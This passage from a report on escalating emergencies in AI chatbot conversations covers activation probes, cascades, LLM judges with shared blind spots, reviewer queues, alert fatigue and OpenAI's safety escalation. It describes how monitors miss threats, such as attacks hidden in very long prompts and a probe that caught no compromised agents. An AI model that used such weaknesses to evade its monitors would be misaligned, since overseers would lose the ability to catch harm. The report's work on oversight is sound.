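The chain can also send the assistant invented emergencies and count how many it recognises. A random sample of 60,000 conversations contains only about 60 real emergencies, but a tester can write 60 invented ones in a few days.

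The rule of three then applies to emergencies instead of to all conversations. If the assistant recognises 60 out of 60, its miss rate among such emergencies is probably below 5%, or fewer than 5 misses a day. Getting the same assurance from random conversations would take 60,000 reviews without a miss. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the exact version of this calculation to work out how many harmless cases an operator needs before setting an alarm threshold. For a 5% limit, the number is log 0.05 / log 0.95, which rounds up to 59.

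A test should include harmless cases too, because an assistant that escalates everything would catch every planted emergency. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used pairs of correct and faulty records. The correct ones were 193 records of tasks in a simulated hospital system, most of them completed by AI agents. Ghafouri made 416 copies of these, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six LLM judges then examined the originals and the copies separately. A judge's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of their originals it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

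The pharmacy chain could give the assistant two versions of an ordinary question about antacids, one of which adds that the customer has pain spreading down the left arm. If the assistant escalates only that version, it has recognised the danger.

But if no tester thinks of a customer who asks for another inhaler during an asthma attack, the assistant could pass every test and still miss that customer. Whenever staff find a real miss in the review sample, they should turn it into new test cases.

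### Lowering the review rate

Intensive review is expensive, so an operator will want to reduce it once the assistant seems reliable. The rule of three shows how much evidence this takes. If reviewers check 100 health conversations and find no missed emergencies, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%, or 150 missed emergencies a day among the chain's 5,000.

Suppose the chain starts by reading all 5,000 conversations in this group each day. Six days without a miss would give it 30,000 reviews and an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 in 10,000, or one miss every two days. It could then read only 10% of the conversations. About 10 misses would then occur for each one that staff read, and staff would need 60 days to complete another 30,000 reviews. The assistant in the example would not qualify for this reduction, since staff would find about 4 misses on the first day. The section on healthcare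 describes a stepped review of this general kind, which Utah uses for prescription renewals by AI.

The chain should return to full review after a miss or an update. It should also write down in advance the conditions for reducing review, because a manager under pressure to save money can easily explain away a miss.

### What an activation probe reads

Another way to save staff time is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes only some of them to a check that uses more compute, and finally to a human. The first detector can be an activation probe. As a language model processes a message, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the conversation is dangerous.

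McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. These include more than medical emergencies, and a conversation can count even if the model answers well. The probes read Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 31 of 80, where each token is represented by 8,192 numbers. The researchers chose an attention probe, which learns two sets of weights, one used to score how serious each token looks and the other used to set how much that token counts. The probe takes the weighted average of the token scores and converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

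The team trained the probes on text written by GPT-4o, which invented serious and trivial situations and then wrote messages about each in four languages and various tones. GPT-4o also rated each message's seriousness and its own confidence in that rating. The team discarded ambiguous and low-confidence examples, along with messages that could be classified simply by counting giveaway words such as "trivial".

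They then tested the probes on six other datasets, two of them medical, again with labels from GPT-4o. The average AUROC was above 0.91, meaning a random serious message scored higher than a random trivial one more than 91% of the time. This was about as good as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, though the largest monitors did better. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter monitor. This roughly millionfold reduction applies only if the operator already runs the assistant's model and can read its activations, which a chain that rents its model usually can't do.

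Accuracy looks worse at a realistic alarm threshold. With false alarms limited to 1% of trivial messages, the best probe caught 43% of the serious ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The pharmacy assistant catches 95% of emergencies at the same false-alarm rate, so a probe like this could not replace its detector. Certain words also misled the probe. It rated a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as serious. Phrases such as "minor wound", which patients who play down their symptoms may use, sometimes lowered the scores of serious messages.

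### Later results on probes

Gao tested a probe combined with a word-based detector on data from the same benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.957, yet it caught only 64% of serious cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, and 74% at one meant to keep them below 10%. The actual false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.3%, because Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the thresholds and had to set them strictly. In a separate test on AI agents that had received malicious instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. Operators should therefore check how many serious cases a probe catches at the threshold they plan to use.

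False alarms should also be counted per conversation. Gao calculates that a detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each message has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten messages, if the errors are independent.

Monitors can also miss a brief warning sign in a long conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. A version that based its score on the most suspicious stretch of text missed 3%. A pharmacy customer might likewise mention chest pain once in a long conversation about vitamins.

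*GateWatch* (2026) describes probes designed to be easier to inspect because their decisions follow readable rules. It stress-tests 1,000 of them at once, although the best ordinary probe is still more accurate. A pharmacy could use such a system to check separately for many kinds of emergency.

### What a cascade gains and what it loses

McKenzie and colleagues scored every message with a probe and sent only those with scores closest to the median to a language-model monitor. They averaged the two scores for these messages and kept the probe's score for the rest. This typically matched the accuracy of using a monitor alone at a half to a third of the cost. One monitor performed as well when it read only the 40% of messages about which the probe was least certain as when it read them all. Adding the probe did not improve the strongest monitor's best accuracy.

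Choosing messages near the median made sense in the test because half of the messages were serious. In the pharmacy example, though, the median conversation is probably about opening hours. McKenzie and colleagues advise against selecting messages this way in real use.

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds instead. It clears a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. The language model reads about 8% of requests. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide margins of error. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

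In both designs, the first stage alone decides some of the cases. Suppose the pharmacy chain builds a cascade with a probe, a language model and staff:

| Stage | Emergencies remaining | Harmless conversations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Probe passes on 90% of emergencies and 10% of the rest | 90 | 9,990 |
| Language model passes on 95% and 5% of these | 85.5 | 500 |
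| Staff recognise 95% of the emergencies they see | 81 | — |

Of the 19 emergencies lost, between 14 and 15 never reach a human, so even staff who made no mistakes would recover only about 4. No later step can recover the 10 that the probe misses, and nobody will know about them unless someone also reads conversations that the probe cleared.

The savings are small by comparison. If the language model costs one cent per conversation, running it on every conversation costs $1,000 a day, and the probe saves about $900 of that. At $500,000 per missed emergency, the saving disappears if the probe misses one emergency every 18 months that the language model would have caught. The language model should therefore read every conversation, and the probe should only add to the ones staff see. A cascade makes more sense when the expensive stage costs much more or a miss costs much less.

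The thresholds should also reflect the base rate of emergencies. Kramár and colleagues at Google gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. For the pharmacy chain, that weighting would still treat each miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. One percentage point of false alarms is 999 conversations, while one percentage point of misses is a single emergency. The chain's own ratio is about 1,000, so it should weight the two rates equally.

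### How well LLM judges find serious errors

An LLM judge can read every cleared conversation after it ends and select some for staff to review, but many of its warnings will be false. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6 answers that most physicians considered unsafe, along with 45% of the safe ones. Because the test had only 6 unsafe answers, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 61%. At a 45% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 44,500 of the chain's cleared conversations a day.

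A more selective judge would be useful. Gemma 3 27B, one of the best in Ghafouri's study, flagged 85% of the faulty records and 3% of the correct ones. If these rates held for the chain, the judge would flag about 3,000 cleared conversations a day, including 4 of the 5 misses. Only one in 700 flagged conversations would be a miss, but staff who read them would still find misses 28 times as often as staff who read at random.

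An automated judge can agree with experts on most cases and still do poorly on the ones that matter. In *TAF-MED* (2026), which tested whether models give unsafe self-treatment advice, a GPT-4o judge matched physicians' labels for 94.3% of 1,200 responses. On the 48 borderline responses, it scored 0.58, where 1 would mean finding all of them with no false alarms. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an assistant at the Mayo Clinic, but the judge marked about 10% of the incorrect responses as correct.

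Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *PatientAgentBench*, a panel of LLM judges gave lower safety scores than clinicians did. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), the judge gave its top rating to 69% of 88 conversations, while human annotators gave it to 48%. An operator can correct for leniency only after comparing its own judge with experts on its own conversations.

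Judges' accuracy depends heavily on what they can see. When Ghafouri showed the judges only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They were far more accurate when they could see the patient data the agent had retrieved. Even with this data, judges sometimes ignored errors they had noticed: in 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge had acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

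Omissions may be especially hard for judges to catch. Ghafouri cites a study in which judges of AI-written clinical notes performed close to chance at spotting missing content. A missed emergency, such as the one behind the antacid question, is usually an omission too. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing judges on known errors of different severity, since a judge may confuse minor errors with life-threatening ones. In Ghafouri's study, the medically trained judge MedGemma missed 4 of 9 tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size caught them all.

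### When the judge shares the assistant's blind spots

A judge that catches 85% of missed emergencies on average should let through fewer than one of the chain's 5 daily misses if its errors are unrelated to the assistant's. But if both models fail to recognise the same unusual descriptions of a heart attack, the judge could approve most of the 5.

There is good evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same company or family. However, using judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as closely related as the errors of judges from the same company.

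Adding more judges brings limited benefit for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. That test was not medical, but Ghafouri found something similar with clinical errors. Combining six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge.

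Two judges in a cascade can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the decision model Jev, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. McKenzie and colleagues had more success with probes and language models, whose errors differed enough for the combination to help. The chain should therefore test a judge on emergencies that its assistant has missed.

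Checks that don't rely on a language model can catch some of the errors that several judges miss. Ghafouri also wrote a program with fixed rules, such as requiring a blood test before certain orders. The program detected 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the judges detected 87%, but together they detected 97%. The rules covered several of the error types that Ghafouri planted. The correct records also had to pass the program before they entered the study, so the test couldn't measure its false alarms. A pharmacy could write similar rules, for example to send staff any conversation in which a customer reports taking more than eight paracetamol tablets in a day.

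## Who reviews, how soon and how reliably

Passing a conversation to staff helps the customer only if somebody opens it in time and recognises the danger. The oversight tier sets how soon that can happen. A tier is a level of human involvement, defined by who looks, whether they look before or after the assistant acts, and how soon. A pharmacy chain might use these five:

| Tier | When a human looks | Who looks | What they can still prevent |
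|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Before the assistant's action takes effect | Pharmacist on duty | The error itself |
| Live hand-off | During the conversation | Pharmacist who takes over the chat | Most of the harm to this user |
| Urgent review | Minutes or hours afterwards | On-call pharmacist who can phone the user | Harm that develops slowly |
| Later sampling | Days afterwards | Staff who read the review sample | The same error in later conversations |
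| Periodic audit | Every few months | Someone outside the team | Weaknesses in the other tiers |

### Matching the tier to the harm

More severe errors justify more review. How late that review can still help depends on how quickly the error takes effect and how easily it can be reversed.

Suppose the assistant can also order repeat prescriptions. The wrong medicine can do lasting harm once a customer has taken it, but most orders can wait an hour, so a pharmacist should approve each one first. The chain could not have every reply approved this way. At one minute per conversation, 100,000 conversations a day would take 1,667 hours to approve, and a customer with chest pressure would have to wait for approval before learning that he needs an ambulance.

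As soon as the assistant suspects a heart attack, it should tell that customer to call an ambulance, and then bring in a pharmacist. If it recommends an antacid instead, a review the next morning would be too late to help him.

Someone who has taken too many paracetamol tablets usually has more time, and a pharmacist who reads the conversation within a few hours can phone her and send her to hospital. The chain needs her number for that, so urgent review, however fast, can't protect customers who chat anonymously.

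For answers about holiday hours, reviewing a sample later is enough. A reviewer could catch a wrong answer before the customer sets off, but if a pharmacist costs $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5. That is as much as the wasted trip, and most of the answers reviewed would be right.

### How many alerts the reviewers get

Suppose the chain uses a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity to find people like the man with chest pressure. It catches 95% of emergencies, or 95 of the 100 each day. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, or 4,995 of the 99,900 each day. Staff therefore receive 5,090 alerts a day, of which 1.9% are real emergencies.

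At five minutes per alert, the reviews take about 424 hours a day, or 53 eight-hour shifts. The standard version of the assistant catches just as many emergencies, but its specificity is four percentage points higher, at 99%. Its 1,094 alerts take 91 hours a day to review, which is 333 fewer.

Even the larger bill is small compared with the harm. At $60 an hour, the chain would pay about $25,000 a day, or $268 for each real emergency it finds, while each missed emergency costs $500,000. The harder problems are the waiting time and keeping reviewers attentive, since a reviewer who closes 96 alerts in a shift will see fewer than two real emergencies.

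### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

Consider one reviewer who covers part of the chain and can handle 12 cases an hour. If a cases arrive each hour, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (12 − a) hours.

The last column of the table adds an invented rate of harm, in which each hour of delay halves the benefit of reaching a user.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average benefit that remains |
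|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 90% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 59% |
| 11.8 | 98% | 5 hours | 22% |

Between the last two rows, the workload rises by 7% and the delay becomes five times as long. Cases arrive irregularly, so they sometimes pile up, and the reviewer can clear the backlog only when not handling new cases. That leaves 30 minutes of every hour when 6 cases arrive an hour, but only one minute when 11.8 do. Above 12 an hour, the queue grows without limit.

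The formula comes from M/M/1, the simplest model in queueing theory. The model assumes that a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, without pausing while any are waiting, and that customers never give up. It also assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times vary randomly around an average of five minutes, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time at 11 cases an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60.

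The model also assumes that the queue has been running for a long time. If a reviewer starts an eight-hour shift with an empty inbox and gets 11.8 cases an hour, the delay will be a little under an hour by the end of the shift. The average delay would approach five hours only after weeks of unbroken work. But real cases cluster around busy times of day and faulty updates, which makes delays longer than the model predicts.

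Reviewers do better sharing one queue than working from separate inboxes. The chain's 5,090 alerts a day come to 212 an hour, just within the capacity of 18 reviewers on duty around the clock. Under similar assumptions, a case would wait an average of 14 minutes to be opened with 18 reviewers and about one minute with 20. An operator that wants to meet a deadline therefore has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle. Setting a target isn't enough. OpenAI, covered in the next section, has a one-hour review target and a reported backlog.

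### Priority queues and night cover

Reviewers in the chain can also take the most urgent cases first. Suppose 11 cases an hour reach the single reviewer, 1 of them urgent, and she finishes her current case before starting an urgent one. On average, urgent cases then take 10 minutes instead of an hour, and the others take 65 minutes.

Most of this gain disappears if the detector labels too much as urgent. If it marks 10 of the 11 cases urgent, those 10 take about 33 minutes and the other takes more than five and a half hours. Some clinic systems grade their alerts for this reason, as the section on healthcare describes.

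A priority queue also makes ranking errors more harmful. ChatGPT Health identified its asthma patient as needing care but usually rated him as able to wait 24–48 hours. A detector with the same weakness would put him in the slow queue, where he would wait longer than in a queue without priorities. The chain can limit the harm by moving a case up after a maximum wait, or as soon as the user writes again with a new symptom.

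Neither measure helps while nobody is on duty. Suppose the reviewer works from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 3 alerts an hour arrive overnight. She starts the day with 30 alerts waiting, and 6 new ones arrive each hour. She can handle 12 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 6 an hour and lasts until about 1 p.m. A customer who described chest pain at 10 p.m. waits at least ten hours for a reply.

A daily average would hide this, because she has more than enough time for the cases over a full 24 hours. The chain could pay someone to be on call for urgent alerts only, or share night reviewers with other pharmacies. Until it does, at night the assistant should tell anyone with a possible emergency to call an ambulance or go straight to a hospital, and it should not promise that a pharmacist will be in touch soon.

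### Alert fatigue

The queueing examples assume that reviewers recognise every emergency they open. Hospitals and clinics have used automated alerts for decades, and their staff dismiss most of them. In a hospital emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, physicians overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts. The systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy alerts is over 90% in current systems. At two large American centres, the allergy-alert override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

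Physicians may be right to override an alert, since many of these alerts are of little use. In the emergency department, they overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so they were not dismissing alerts indiscriminately. But a reviewer who is used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

Researchers disagree about what causes this fatigue. Staff may get too many alerts at once to pick out the useful ones, or they may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions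 and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

The evidence favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so a clinician who averaged two more per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share. Repeats were also associated with lower acceptance, and about a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, though it should have if clinicians were getting used to them.

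The study was observational, so clinicians with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite conflicting results. In one earlier study, the response rate to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but a systematic review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Still, repeated alerts are easy to reduce. If one worried customer sends the pharmacy assistant six messages about the same headache, the chain should show its pharmacist a single alert containing all six.

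### Sepsis alerts and pressure to comply

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to accept false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals use a program from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to score every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the program's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits.

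With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, depending on the health system. The burden looks worse when counted in alerts instead of patients, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The pharmacy chain's detector would raise about 54 alerts per emergency, mainly because emergencies are much rarer among its users than sepsis is among the patients.

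Correct sepsis alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered tests or treatment for a suspected infection, so a nurse can examine the patient before treatment starts. This is urgent review as defined above. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different number of alerts.

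The usual remedy for too many alerts is to silence them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a more serious drawback in 31,951 hospitalisations, where the program gave 24 false alerts for each true one before silencing. Silencing lowered the program's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and that the silence then suppresses the later, correct one. They used a version of the program that was not tuned to local patients, and tuning would probably improve its results.

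A pharmacy chain that ignored alerts about a user for eight hours after a false alarm would run the same risk. Someone whose mild cough triggered an alert at noon may describe trouble breathing at four. The chain should ignore only repeats of the same complaint, and stop ignoring alerts when the user mentions a new symptom.

Staff can also feel unable to dismiss an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard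 them prescribed a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

This is one nurse's account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. It does illustrate that review is useful only if the reviewer has the authority to disagree. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told the magazine that checking alerts took staff away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Hospital policy required staff to check every alert from a central monitoring team at the bedside, though he estimated that about half were false.

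### When reviewers accept a wrong answer

People who review an AI assistant's conversations often see the assistant's assessment alongside them. If the assistant has assessed a user's symptoms as "probably indigestion", the reviewer may agree too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence.

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial in Pakistan, published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.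 About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the second group's advice was sound, so the differences on the cases with errors were probably about twice as large as these average differences.

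Liu and colleagues, who studied whether models follow stated costs, cite this trial as evidence that physicians frequently missed the errors. That goes a little further than the result, which is a difference in scores rather than a count of missed errors. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It had no untrained group either, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice.

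The effect was much larger in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product might make fewer mistakes, but its users would not necessarily be more alert to them.

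People also correct many errors with an AI's help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a language-model system. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

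The physicians resisted bad advice more often when they saw no support for it in the cited sources. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no such support, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported CORA. These counts are small, and physicians who were already persuaded may have judged the sources more kindly. But the result raises doubts about a common safeguard, which is to have reviewers commit to an opinion before seeing the machine's. These physicians had done that, and they still switched to a wrong answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA.

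One trial in ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's reports with the notes of those who did not, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians evidently did not just copy the chatbot. But nobody planted serious errors in the reports, so the comparison doesn't show how the physicians would have handled one.

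### Interfaces that help reviewers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), which tested a possible remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

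Three language models from different families produced the ratings, so the ratings can alert a reviewer only to errors that those models detect, and models often miss the same errors. A green light on a wrong answer might even make the reviewer less careful. The published summary gives one score across all six cases, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. Written reasoning may work better. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists who received a step-by-step rationale from GPT-4 were more accurate than those who received a bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses, even though the researchers had left GPT-4's mistakes in place. A pharmacist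 can check a written step such as "the pain does not spread" against what the customer wrote, which she cannot do with a coloured patch on an image or a single score.

The pharmacy chain could apply this by putting the customer's words at the top of each alert and marking the phrases that triggered it. The assistant's assessment and reasons would come below. No study here tested that layout on reviewers of chatbot conversations.

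### Whether human review makes a low threshold safe

Operators often argue, with some reason, that they can set a very low escalation threshold because a human will sort out the false alarms. Reviewers cost little compared with a missed emergency, and a pharmacist who takes over a chat can ask questions and spare most users a needless trip to hospital. But a lower threshold may not find more emergencies if she gets worse at recognising them as the number of alerts grows.

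The chain can calculate how far its staff's recognition of emergencies could fall before the cautious version lost its advantage. The standard version sends staff 1,094 alerts a day, of which 95 are emergencies. If staff recognise 95% of those emergencies, they find about 90. The cautious version sends nearly five times as many alerts, 5,094, of which 99 are emergencies. Equally reliable staff would find about 94, but if their recognition rate fell by more than about four percentage points, to below 91%, they would find fewer than with the standard version.

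The research on alerts does not establish the size of that drop. Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, most of them routine, and the automation-bias trials used cases with many planted errors rather than long runs of harmless ones. Both still give reason to doubt that the drop would be zero. *AI Consilium* also cites two randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model were not clearly better than the model alone, so adding a human to a model does not automatically improve accuracy.

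The order of events matters more than the exact figure. If the assistant waits for a pharmacist to confirm an alert before it advises calling an ambulance, a tired or absent pharmacist can turn a correct detection into a miss. If it gives the urgent advice immediately and the pharmacist joins afterwards, her mistakes do much less damage, provided that she does not talk the user out of following it. More users will then receive unnecessary warnings, and those who get several may start to ignore them too. Giving the advice first is still better for the fastest emergencies. For a possible paracetamol overdose, where an hour's delay usually does little harm, the pharmacist can check first if the queue is short.

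The chain can measure the decline directly by planting invented emergencies among the alerts and counting how many its reviewers recognise. It would need a little over 600 planted cases at each threshold, or about 20 a day for a month, to distinguish 95% recognition from 91% with reasonable confidence. At the cautious version's volume, these would add less than half a percent to the reviewers' work.

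## How OpenAI escalates threats to life

OpenAI's ChatGPT gets the same mixture of trivial and grave messages as the pharmacy assistant, but from far more people. By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called such cases "extremely rare", but critics quoted in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) pointed out that this is still a large number of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people a week.

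Spending five minutes on each of those people would take nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers. OpenAI has only a small team for its most sensitive reviews, so it has to use software to select which conversations the team sees. The software detects only what the company has set it up to detect. OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. As a result, the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

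### From an automated flag to the police

*Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, describes how OpenAI handles threats of violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models and tools that compare files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful material. When a system flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules or pass the case on for closer review.

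If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to other people.

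OpenAI can also alert someone close to the user. Each kind of notice has its own trigger, and a mistaken one does a different amount of harm:

| Who gets the notice | What triggers it | What a false alarm might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parent with an account linked to a teenager's | Possible acute distress or, since July 2026, closure of the teenager's account over violence | A worried parent and an uncomfortable talk |
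| Trusted Contact whom an adult has chosen | A possible serious risk of self-harm | An awkward call from a friend |
| Police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | An unannounced police visit or an arrest |

Under the threshold rule, the more harm a false alarm would do, the more likely the danger should be before OpenAI sends the notice. A single threshold for all three notices would either send the police to too many people or alert too few friends.

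### A review in under an hour

OpenAI launched the second kind of notice in May 2026 and describes it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send the notice. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in with the user, but it doesn't include any part of the conversation.

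The user can get help before the reviewer responds, because ChatGPT should already have suggested a crisis line or emergency services where appropriate. This report recommended the same order, with help first and review second, for the pharmacy's fastest emergencies. The hour's delay applies only to the message to a friend, and it gives the reviewer time to stop some unnecessary messages.

Trusted Contact can still miss people before the review stage. A fast review can't help a user who is never flagged, and detection was unreliable for the crisis banner in the ChatGPT Health test. Trusted Contact may use a better detector. The feature also can't help people who have nobody to nominate when they enrol, even though OpenAI cites social connection as one of the most important protections against suicide.

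A one-hour target also requires reviewers with time to spare, as the queueing examples showed. An anonymous former investigator told The Observer that flagged conversations had waited months for review at OpenAI. This is one person's claim, and it may not concern the queue for Trusted Contact notices. OpenAI set no time limit for reviewing threats of violence in its April post, so a long wait there would not break a published target. The company could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how long reviews take, including the slowest ones.

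California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referring them to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. The law does not require a human to review the conversation or alert anyone else. It also exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it might not cover the pharmacy chain's assistant. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude likewise set a minimum for what the model tells a user whose life is at risk.

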